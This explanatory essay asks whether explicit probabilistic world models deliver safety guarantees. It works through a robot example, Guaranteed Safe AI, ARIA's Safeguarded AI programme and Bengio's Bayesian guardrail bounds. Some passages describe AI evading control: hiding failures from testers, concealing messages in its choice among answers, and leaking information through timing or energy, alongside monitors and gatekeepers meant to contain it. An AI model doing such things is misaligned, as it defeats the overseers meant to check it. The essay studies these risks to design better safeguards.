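# Do explicit probabilistic world models deliver the safety guarantees claimed for them?

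## What is an explicit probabilistic world model, and how does an AI system use one?

An explicit probabilistic world model is a mathematical description of part of the world, with stated variables and probabilities, that an AI system consults when it predicts or acts. Today's best-known AI systems are instead deep neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through billions of numerical weights, and nobody wrote down what the individual weights stand for.

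Some researchers and companies argue that a system that reasons with an explicit model would be safer than a deep network because it would be easier to audit, better at representing its own uncertainty, and open to mathematical proofs about the harm it can do. The main programmes are Guaranteed Safe AI, a research agenda that would formally check an AI's actions against a world model; Scientist AI, the project of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; and active inference, a framework from neuroscience that the company VERSES applies to AI. The proposals differ a good deal, but they use much the same arithmetic, which a small example can show.

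### A robot and a wet floor

The calculation starts from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, split this model into two parts. The prior gives the probability of each cause before any observations, and the likelihood gives the probability of an observation given each possible cause.

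For example, a delivery robot has to cross a floor. The hidden cause is the state of the floor, dry or wet, and the robot's engineers set the prior at 0.9 for dry and 0.1 for wet. The observation is a sensor reading of whether the floor looks glossy. A "glossy" reading has probability 0.1 if the floor is dry and 0.8 if it is wet.

The robot can run this model forward as a simulator. Out of 1,000 imagined floors, 900 are dry and 90 of those look glossy; 100 are wet and 80 of those look glossy. The robot can also invert the model to infer whether a floor is wet, since its sensor detects gloss but not water. Of the 170 glossy floors, 80 are wet, so after one glossy reading the probability of a wet floor is 80/170, or about 0.47. This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the data. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation, in which each prior is multiplied by its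 likelihood and then divided by the total so that the results sum to one.

P(wet | glossy) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) use "Bayesian inference" only for this step. They treat building the model, checking it and replacing it when it fails as separate tasks, which in their account make up most of the work in applied statistics.

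Prediction comes next. Suppose that crossing at speed causes a collision with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.05 on a wet one. The state of the floor is still uncertain, so the robot's software averages the two figures, weighting each by its posterior probability:

| Floor | Prior | Probability of "glossy" | Posterior | Probability of collision at speed | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
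| Dry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.0235 |

The predicted risk is about 2.4%. The last step is to compare this with a limit set by the engineers. If the limit is 1%, the robot slows down. Before the reading, the same calculation with the prior probabilities gave a risk of 0.59%, so the robot would have crossed at speed. Researchers call this kind of check a guardrail. It blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold.

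People choose the limit and, to a large extent, the prior. If the engineers had set the prior for a wet floor at 0.02, the predicted risk after the same glossy reading would have been 0.8%, and the robot would have kept its speed. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can find the number that led to it and dispute it, which is a large part of the appeal of an explicit model.

The floor in this example stays the same whatever the robot does, but most world models also describe how actions change the hidden state. A robotics exercise in the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03* puts a robot in front of a door that is equally likely to be open or closed. The camera outputs "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed, so one "open" reading raises the probability of an open door to 0.75. The robot then pushes the door, which opens a closed door with probability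 0.8. Before the camera takes another reading, the model's probability of an open door is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, and a second "open" reading raises it to 0.98. A robot can repeat this cycle of prediction and correction for as long as it runs.

The floor calculation considers only two possible floors. A model's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it can assign nonzero probability, and Bayes' rule only redistributes probability within that class. A floor covered in oil is outside the class here, so its probability is zero before the reading and remains zero afterward.

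Larger systems have much larger hypothesis classes. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system whose hypotheses are entire scientific models, with uncertainty about the model's structure, its numerical parameters and the hidden states. Friston and colleagues make the same distinction. For the robot, the hidden state is whether this floor is wet. One parameter is how often wet floors look glossy; the 0.8 is an estimate, and the true value might be 0.6. The structure includes whether anything besides water, such as low sunlight, makes a floor look glossy. A thorough Bayesian puts a prior on all three and averages over them when predicting. The calculation above took the parameters and the structure as known.

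### The same robot with a neural network

The robot could instead use a policy network, a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a speed. The engineers train it by trial and error. The robot, or a simulation of it, makes many thousands of crossings, gaining points for deliveries and losing points for collisions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The trained network may well slow down on glossy floors. It may do so more appropriately than the explicit model, since a camera image holds far more than one bit of information about gloss. But the network has no entry for the share of floors that are wet. Its assumptions about that share are implicit in its weights and in the mix of floors in its training, so an engineer has to run experiments to find them out.

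If the building's owner tightens the limit from 1% to 0.5%, the explicit system needs only one number changed, while the policy network needs a new scoring scheme and more training. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes the same point more generally: a model of how the world responds to actions can be used for many tasks, but a policy is fitted to the reward it was trained on and must be learned again from scratch for a new task.

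A neural network can also output probabilities. Engineers could train one to take the image as input and return "wet: 0.47". But the output doesn't include the steps that led to that number, so nobody can tell from it whether the number reflects a high rate of wet floors in the training data or a strong cue in this image.

### Systems in between

Many current systems combine the two approaches, and researchers do not use "explicit" and "implicit" consistently to classify them. Oh calls a world model explicit if it has a separate dynamics function that can be rolled forward, even if that function is a neural network. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and "implicit" for dynamics stored in a network's parameters. The safety argument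 needs something close to that paper's definition of "explicit", because an auditor wants variables with a stated meaning, and a function that can be rolled forward may not have them.

World models learned as neural networks are the most common mixed case. They compress the history of observations into an internal state and predict how a given action will change it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families. Dreamer, for example, learns its behaviour from trajectories generated inside its own model. MuZero searches ahead with a model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but not what the agent would observe. In both, the internal state is a list of unlabelled numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that a state adequate for the task can still be inadequate for safety, because two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ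 in the fact that determines which action is safe. If the delivery robot's training reward counted parcels and ignored collisions, little in its training would lead the network to distinguish wet floors from dry ones.

A language model can also write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that includes random draws. Running the program simulates the world, and a general-purpose algorithm can invert it to infer hidden states from observations. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, had a language model write four short programs for each task, covering the starting state, the effects of actions, the sensor reports and the reward. They tested the method on small simulated worlds and on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot that searched rooms for an apple. One of their examples is a classic puzzle in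 which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before opening one. In the correct program, a single line sets the probability of hearing the tiger behind the correct door to 0.85.

A line like that would be useful to an auditor, but the number in it may not be reliable. The system scored its candidate programs by coverage, the share of recorded events to which a program gives any probability above zero, because finer measures had proved prone to overfitting. The program's structure has passed this test, but its probabilities remain untested, since 0.6 would score the same as 0.85.

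Other projects divide the work differently. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new program for every question, because a fixed model covers only the variables someone put into it. These programs matched people's judgments about sporting contests better than language models alone did, which is evidence about how people reason but little evidence of the programs' accuracy. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a robot's software writes code that predicts what each motion should change, and discards plans that fail in the code before the robot tries any. Murphy's system uses a language model to propose new hypotheses only when its best current one predicts badly. The resulting laws are readable but not always right. After 15 experiments on one simulated reaction, the system had settled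 on a neat formula of the wrong form, with an error of 0.115 when the maximum for a pass was 0.05.

Some systems have hypotheses that a person can read but use an opaque model to compute one of the terms in Bayes' rule. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) learns video games by weighing hypotheses about the rules, each written as a readable program. It updates the probabilities of these hypotheses based on its own play and on advice given in words. A large language model provides the probability of each piece of advice under each hypothesis.

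Neural networks can also do the inverting. People write the generative model, draw many pairs of causes and observations from it, and train a network to recover the causes from the observations. Inference on a real observation then takes one pass through the network, which requires little computation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this is usually called amortized inference because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this, aimed at complex models and large data sets on which standard Bayesian methods are slow. The wet floor example doesn't need it, since the exact answer takes one line to calculate. The generative model in such a system is still explicit, but the network computes the posterior using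 its learned weights.

TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, does not build a model of the particular data it is given. Its developers trained it on a vast range of synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian inference directly on new ones. Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, compared it with a coding agent that writes and revises readable models in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. On 500 noisy data points, about 6% of them corrupted, the agent's model scored 1.23 and TabPFN 1.25, where lower is better; on 68 points they tied. The agent's lead means little because it had many attempts at the same test set. Dürr stresses that the Stan model includes an explicit estimate of the corrupted fraction, close to the true 6%, whereas TabPFN offers no priors to inspect or assumptions to dispute.

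### A wrong model and an inexact calculation

The robot's figure of 2.4% can be wrong because the model is wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters exactly describes the process that produced the data, and misspecified if no setting does. Jewson regards misspecification as normal in applied work and as something more data generally cannot fix.

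The figure can also be wrong because the calculation is inexact, and either fault can occur without the other. Computing the posterior exactly requires a sum over every hypothesis. The robot's model has two, but a realistic model may have more than any computer could evaluate. Approximate inference is any method that estimates the posterior because computing it exactly would take too long. Gelman and colleagues use "approximate" more strictly, for methods that would miss the exact answer even with unlimited computing time.

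### Active inference

Active inference is a family of systems that use an explicit model and, by design, approximate inference. The agent holds a generative model and an approximate posterior, and it adjusts the posterior to reduce variational free energy. This quantity is never smaller than the surprise of an observation, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A glossy reading has probability 0.17, so its surprise is 1.77 in natural logarithms. If the agent leaves the probability of a wet floor at 0.1 after the reading, the free energy is 2.09. Raising that probability to 0.47, the answer given by Bayes' rule, reduces the free energy to its minimum of 1.77. To choose an action, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, which is lower for plans that lead to preferred outcomes and for plans that yield information. A robot might therefore take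 a second reading before it crossed. The model represents preferred outcomes as ones with a high prior probability. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from VERSES, proposed the framework as a foundation for AI in general. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, argue that the agent's behaviour depends only on its generative model, so making the agent safe means choosing the right model, which they describe as an open problem.

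## What guarantees are claimed, and what does a proof about a model say about the world?

Supporters of explicit world models make four claims about safety, often without distinguishing them. VERSES claims that people can inspect a system built on active inference and see why it acted as it did. Bengio and LawZero claim that a Scientist AI's uncertainty would be trustworthy, so that its confidence would drop in unfamiliar situations. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI claim that a mathematical proof can bound the risk a system poses. LawZero also claims that an AI trained only to predict would have no hidden goals.

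A system can have any one of these properties without the rest. Anyone can read the 0.8 in the delivery robot's model, but it may still be wrong. A neural network can be well calibrated, meaning that events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time, even though nobody can interpret its weights. A proof with wide enough margins hardly depends on the exact probabilities. A proof can also apply to an AI with hidden goals, because Guaranteed Safe AI treats the AI that proposes plans as untrusted and puts the checks outside it.

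### World model, specification and verifier

The fullest statement of the claim about proof is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It defines a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In this framework, a guarantee is what the certificate establishes, so it is by definition relative to the world model.

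For the delivery robot, the specification might require the probability of a collision during a day's work to stay below 1%. The guardrail described earlier checked one crossing at a time, but a verifier would have to show that the robot's whole method of choosing speeds keeps the day's collision probability under that limit for every sequence of floors the model allows. Formal verification means proving that a design meets its specification in every case the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried.

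The AI that proposes the plans can be a large neural network that nobody understands. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, stresses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the proof concerns the formal world model and the outputs, so nobody has to reason about billions of weights. An untrusted AI can even search for the proof, because checking a proof certificate is much easier than finding one. A classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that cannot rise as the system runs. If the system starts below a certain level of this quantity and every dangerous state lies above that level, the system never reaches a dangerous state. A neural network can suggest such a function, and a small, trusted program can check it.

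Certificates also differ in strength. Ammann distinguishes a plain yes-or-no proof ("these two subsystems never run at the same time") from a proof of a sound bound ("the chance of overheating is at most 1%"). A weaker kind shows only that a computation would arrive at a valid bound if it ran for long enough, so it doesn't guarantee the number computed so far.

The framework grades world models by how much assurance they provide:

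| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training and testing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generative model of causes and effects that people can probe on particular points |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
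| 5 | None needed, because safety holds in every possible world |

Level 0 falls outside the framework because it gives the verifier nothing to check against. The definition allows the other levels, but its supporters do not trust them all equally. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one defender conceded that a black-box model could predict the variables that define harm, but added that people might not trust it very much without a further guarantee about how it learned. Ammann wants models that humans can fully audit, which points to Level 3 or above. At Level 1, a verifier could produce a correct proof about a simulator that contains errors nobody can find.

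### What the proof leaves open

Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps. Suppose also that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, the world does something the model rules out with probability at most e. The proof applies for as long as the world stays within the model, which it does for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n.

P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − e)^n

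| Chance of model error per step (e) | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A model that is right at 99.9% of steps supports a guarantee of only a 0.37 probability of safety over 1,000 steps. Raising that to 0.99 requires an error rate near one in 100,000. These probabilities are lower limits, and the actual probability of safety may be much higher. For example, if one floor in a thousand has oil on it and the robot's model leaves out oil, the robot may slide a little and hit nothing, but the proof can't establish whether it is safe on that floor.

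The same arithmetic covers a model whose probabilities are slightly off, if e is the largest possible error in the probability of any set of outcomes at one step. The accumulated error is added to the risk of harm that the proof allows inside the model. If that allowed risk is 1%, and e is 0.00001 over 1,000 steps, the real risk could be about 2%.

The proof does not supply e, so someone has to estimate it from real-world evidence. Ammann would put that burden on the developers of any system above some threshold of risk or capability. The obvious method is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. If N independent trials show no departure from the model, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that e is below about 3/N. To support a figure of 0.00001, the developer needs about 300,000 independent trials with no departures. Those trials must also resemble the conditions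 the system will meet in use, including the situations its own plans lead it into.

That last requirement is hard to meet. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of the paper's co-authors, Ammann argued that testing an AI cannot be enough, because the AI might hide its failures from the testers and because a powerful system will push the world into conditions that nobody tested. A world model avoids the first problem, since a floor doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it. It still faces the second, because old measurements of e go out of date if the AI changes the world.

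Ammann cites civil engineering as a precedent. According to the account on The Cognitive Revolution, about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now put the chance of collapse below one in a million for a stated load. It is a good precedent, and it shows what establishing e requires. Those engineers had a long record of real loads on real bridges to correct their models against, which an AI system in a new domain would lack at first.

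A model can work well even when e is unknown. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers replaced it in the simulation with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound.

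The proposed remedy is a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and hands control to a cautious backup when they disagree. In one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is always safe. Engineers can also verify a system for a short period and renew its permission to operate afterwards.

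Short periods are not enough without an effective monitor. With e at 0.001, the guarantee is 0.99 over ten steps but falls to 0.37 over a hundred such periods in a row. If the monitor catches 99% of departures in time for the backup to recover, the rate of uncaught departures falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps rises to 0.99. To claim that guarantee, someone has to show that the monitor does catch 99% of departures in time.

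Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, objected in the comments on Ammann's reply that monitoring would be entirely pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. The calculation suggests that monitoring still has a point, since the guarantee holds only under a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition is met. But the objection is fair to the extent that it targets the word "guaranteed", because the final figure depends on a measured error rate and a measured detection rate, which makes it an empirical estimate that relies partly on a proof.

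### Proving safety over many models at once

One way to make e smaller is to make the model less specific. The verifier can prove that a plan is safe in every model in a large set, and the proof then holds as long as the set contains the true model.

Interval probabilities are the simplest version. Suppose the robot's engineers, who set the prior for a wet floor at 0.1, are only willing to say that it lies between 0.02 and 0.2. After a glossy reading, the risk of a collision at speed is between 0.8% and 3.4%, and a verifier has to use the upper figure. Before any reading, the upper figure is 1.08%, just over the limit of 1%, so the robot must slow down on floors it would have crossed at speed under the single prior.

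A nondeterministic model goes further by listing what may happen without giving probabilities, and the proof must hold whichever outcome occurs. Ammann calls the goal a sound overapproximation, a model loose enough to include everything the real system can do. For example, the claim might be that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without specifying what it will be. Such a claim can be true without being exact, and it doesn't require measuring the starting conditions completely.

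It is easy to make a model sound by letting anything happen in it, but then no action is allowed. Suppose the engineers add "some other substance" to the robot's list of floors, without giving it a probability or limiting how slippery it can be. The worst case at speed is then a certain collision, so the robot will creep across every floor or stay where it is. To get it moving again, somebody must state how slippery a floor can be, and that statement can be wrong.

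Ammann's own example from biology shows the same trade-off. Ammann argues that we can guarantee a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann concedes that this test is so cautious that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The proof also assumes that the list of proteins is complete and that the models of their interactions miss nothing that matters.

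Hatfield-Dodds dismissed as "risible" the idea that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. A commenter on Dalrymple and colleagues' work argued that a model used to vet computer code must tell safe code from code with an unknown security flaw. Otherwise the only cautious choice is to run no code at all, but a model with that ability probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI it is checking.

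The defender in that discussion answered that a model need only predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers prove protocols secure under certain assumptions without predicting the people who use them, and engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. The critic replied that anything in the world can influence a safety variable, so predicting that variable may be as hard as predicting everything. The defender is right about properties that engineers can isolate by building a good barrier, such as "The AI never communicates outside this channel", and the critic is right about properties they can't isolate that way, such as "Nobody comes to harm from this AI's advice".

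### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, argues that the world is too complex to model. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software, but not the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer running the code. Ammann accepts the distinction but replies that sound overapproximation and monitoring can extend the method to physical systems, with AI doing much of the work of building models. On this last point, Dickson answers that AI will help most with proving theorems, while the hard work lies earlier, in modelling and specification.

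Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In Ammann's view, it is ill suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless enough people are involved for their behaviour to average out. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

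This creates a difficulty, because Ammann also aims the method at AI systems that could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The nearest thing to an answer is to restrict what people see. If the verifier accepted a solution only when it was provably the only correct one, the AI could only give it or withhold it, which would convey at most one bit of information. The AI then couldn't hide messages in its choice among equally good answers.

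This is a neat way to contain an AI, but few useful tasks have exactly one correct answer. A railway, for example, may have thousands of safe timetables. Ammann suggests capping the information in the AI's choice instead. A ten-bit cap would still let the AI choose among 1,024 plans. Another commenter on Ammann's reply pointed out that an AI could leak more information through the time or energy it spends on each answer. The same commenter proposed treating people as safe from any message below some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows what that number should be.

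Other critics think the specification is the hard part. Harm has no agreed mathematical definition, and a system that perfectly satisfies a flawed definition can do a lot of damage. In a comment that Ammann quotes, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich went further, arguing that safety in an open world would require perfect measurement of one's own ignorance, and that this is impossible. Proponents reply that engineers can rule out certain states without specifying everything people value. They can require a system to reach its target while avoiding a list of forbidden conditions, and use other AI tools to search for cases in which the list gives absurd results.

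Steve Omohundro, another co-author, shows in the same comments how much a modest specification can achieve. His example is a DNA synthesis machine, which an AI might misuse to make a pathogen. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine makes only those. The verifier would need a model of the machine and its attackers, but not of the human body, because it wouldn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. The proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement, though in practice it may be better to leave the biology to the board.

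### Does it help to state the assumptions?

Ammann's most general reply is that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that Guaranteed Safe AI makes those beliefs explicit. The first claim is clearly true. For example, a developer who releases a chatbot after testing it on 10,000 prompts assumes that the prompts it gets after release will be much like the ones tested.

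The second half is true of only some assumptions. An auditor can dispute the prior for a wet floor, but the assumption that oil is impossible isn't written anywhere in the robot's model, so the auditor has to think of oil to notice that it's missing. A formal model does make such omissions easier to find, since the list of floors is short and anyone can ask what else belongs on it.

Stating an assumption also doesn't reduce the testing needed to support it. For the plan of 1,000 steps and the target of 0.99, the developer could establish e by testing about 300,000 single steps and finding no departures from the model. Or the developer could ignore the model and run the whole plan about 300 times without an accident, which is also 300,000 steps and gives 95% confidence that the plan fails less than 1% of the time. Both methods assume that the trials resemble real use. Running the whole plan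 is a slightly easier test to pass, because it counts only accidents, while the test of the model also counts harmless departures from it.

So for one plan used repeatedly, the proof saves no testing. It helps when the plans change, because a model that has passed its 300,000 steps can support proofs about a new plan or a new AI, as long as these stay within the conditions of the test. The direct method has to start again. Developers can also check a model's predictions against events they would never want to cause. Engineers can't make a power grid collapse 300 times, but they can compare a grid model with years of ordinary fluctuations and a few real failures. A physical process also has no motive to deceive its testers, whereas an AI tested directly might have one.

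These solid advantages are largest where one well-understood system is paired with many different controllers, as with a power grid. They are smaller where the modelled system changes in response to the AI, as people and markets do. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. Even if that is true, a system with a proof may still be unsafe, because the proof can be valid when the model or the specification is wrong.

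### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The largest attempt to build the design is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme aimed, in its original thesis of early 2024, to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

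Both aims have changed. ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon be able to do the modelling and proving without special training. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into the mathematical toolkit. It later dropped a planned second call for projects on "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity.

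ARIA's stated reason for the second change is relevant to the whole framework. The programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than the general-purpose chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, for instance by securing the software that infrastructure depends on.

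As of December 2026, most of the results are tools, models and newly funded work. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The team on an earlier project about pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and is working with industrial partners on applications. ARIA reports no AI system in everyday use with a proved bound on the harm it can do. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" in early 2025. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and many funded projects had yet to report. The dispute remains open because the programme runs until the end of 2027,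 but the cancelled call for physical applications would have been the most direct test.

Cybersecurity is the field best suited to this kind of proof, because a program is already a formal object and the gap between it and its model is much narrower than for something physical like a wet floor. Ammann reports that formally verified components from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was a small operating-system core called seL4. The evidence about how the real systems behave came from the attacks. The current programme's 2026 funding call similarly has one track for building verified components and another for adversarial evaluation.

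ARIA still plans to work on physical systems, and Ammann's programme thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. For climate models and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and the thesis makes helping people audit these a separate research goal. Dickson had identified much the same difficulty.

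## Can a system bound the risk of an action without knowing which model is true?

In Guaranteed Safe AI, a verifier proves what follows from a supplied world model. A guardrail could instead hold many rival models, weigh each by the evidence, and limit the risk under whichever one is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved bounds for such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Each candidate model, which they call a theory, assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to any proposed action.

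The argument starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the other members may outweigh the one who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the committee's figure. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the committee should take the highest estimate only from members whose theories are still credible given the data. The mathematics is mostly about how improbable a theory must become before the committee can safely ignore it.

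In the delivery robot's model, the risk is 0.1% on a dry floor and 5% on a wet one. After a glossy reading, the weighted average was 2.4%, which is not the risk on either floor. A guardrail that takes the highest risk predicted by any credible theory would use 5% until the evidence had all but ruled out a wet floor.

### Independent data

Suppose that observations are drawn independently from one true distribution, that the theories are distinct and countable, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior of the true theory converges to 1, so that theory is the most probable from some point on.

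The guardrail looks for a "cautious" theory, the one with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Once the truth is the most probable theory, two inequalities hold:

posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

posterior(true) ≥ posterior(cautious)

The cautious theory has a larger product of posterior and harm probability than the true theory, but its posterior is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as high. If the cautious theory's harm probability for an action is below the limit, the true probability is too.

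The theorem does not give the number of observations needed to reach that point. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the rival theory's probabilities are from the true ones. If wet floors look glossy 80% of the time and a rival theory says 60%, the divergence is 0.092, and it takes about 50 readings of wet floors to overcome odds of 100 to 1 against the truth. The worst accidents are usually rare, and evidence about rare events builds up slowly. If one floor in 1,000 has oil on it and the rival theory says one in 10,000, overcoming the same odds takes about 3,300 floors, even for a robot that can detect oil.

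The independence assumption is also unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that learns changes its behaviour, which changes what it observes next.

### Data that depend on the agent's actions

Without independence, the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1, because a rival theory can make the same predictions about everything the agent ever sees. The proof for this case shows only that the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall close to 0.

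It works with the reciprocal of that posterior. Suppose the robot's floor really is wet. The prior for "wet" was 0.1, so the reciprocal starts at 10. A glossy reading, which has probability 0.8 on a wet floor, lowers it to 2.125. A matte reading, with probability 0.2, raises it to 41.5. The average of the two outcomes is

0.8 × 2.125 + 0.2 × 41.5 = 10

which is exactly where it started. In general, if the data come from the true theory, the expected value of the reciprocal after the next observation is never higher than its present value. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a supermartingale.

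Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability to a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding. If the stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, a buyer could wait for that moment, sell, and come out ahead on average. The chance is therefore at most 5%, so with probability at least 95%, the true model's posterior never falls below one twentieth of its prior. More generally, for any d between 0 and 1, the posterior stays above d times the prior with probability at least 1 − d.

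The guardrail uses this to decide which theories remain credible. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least alpha times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If alpha is below d times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − d the truth stays in the credible set at every step, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set

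For the robot with d = 0.05, alpha must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to protect against a wet floor. Two matte readings reduce the probability of "wet" to 0.0055, and a third reduces it to 0.0012, so the robot has to creep until it has taken three matte readings. The original robot, which averaged, would have crossed at speed without taking any readings.

This theorem is strong because it covers all actions and all times at once, so the failure probability d does not compound with the number of steps, unlike the chance of a model error in the single-model calculation. It also holds when the agent changes its surroundings, provided the true theory describes how they change.

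### How small alpha has to be

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior probability of about 0.001. For d = 0.05, alpha must then be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail still takes into account theories with odds of about 20,000 to 1 against them.

Bengio's February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed a much larger class of hypotheses, made up of computer programs, with a prior that halves for every extra bit of length. A true theory 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of code, would have a prior of roughly 2^-1000, so alpha would have to be below about 5 × 10^-303.

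At that level, almost no theories are excluded. A rival theory might be the true theory plus an exception, such as "crossing this corridor next Tuesday will bring the building down". If the exception takes 50 bits to write, the rival has 2^-50, or about 10^-15, times the prior of the true theory. The two make identical predictions until Tuesday, so no earlier data can change that ratio, which is far larger than 10^-303. The same is true of any exception shorter than about 1,000 bits. For almost any action, some exception that short makes it end in disaster, so the guardrail may block nearly everything.

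The required confidence level has very little effect on alpha. Reducing d from 5% to one in a million lowers alpha only as much as making the true theory 16 bits longer. Alpha depends almost entirely on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. If the class of theories is finite, engineers can safely use the smallest prior in it. An infinite class has no smallest prior, so they would have to guess the length of a correct theory of the world, and a guess that is too short voids the guarantee.

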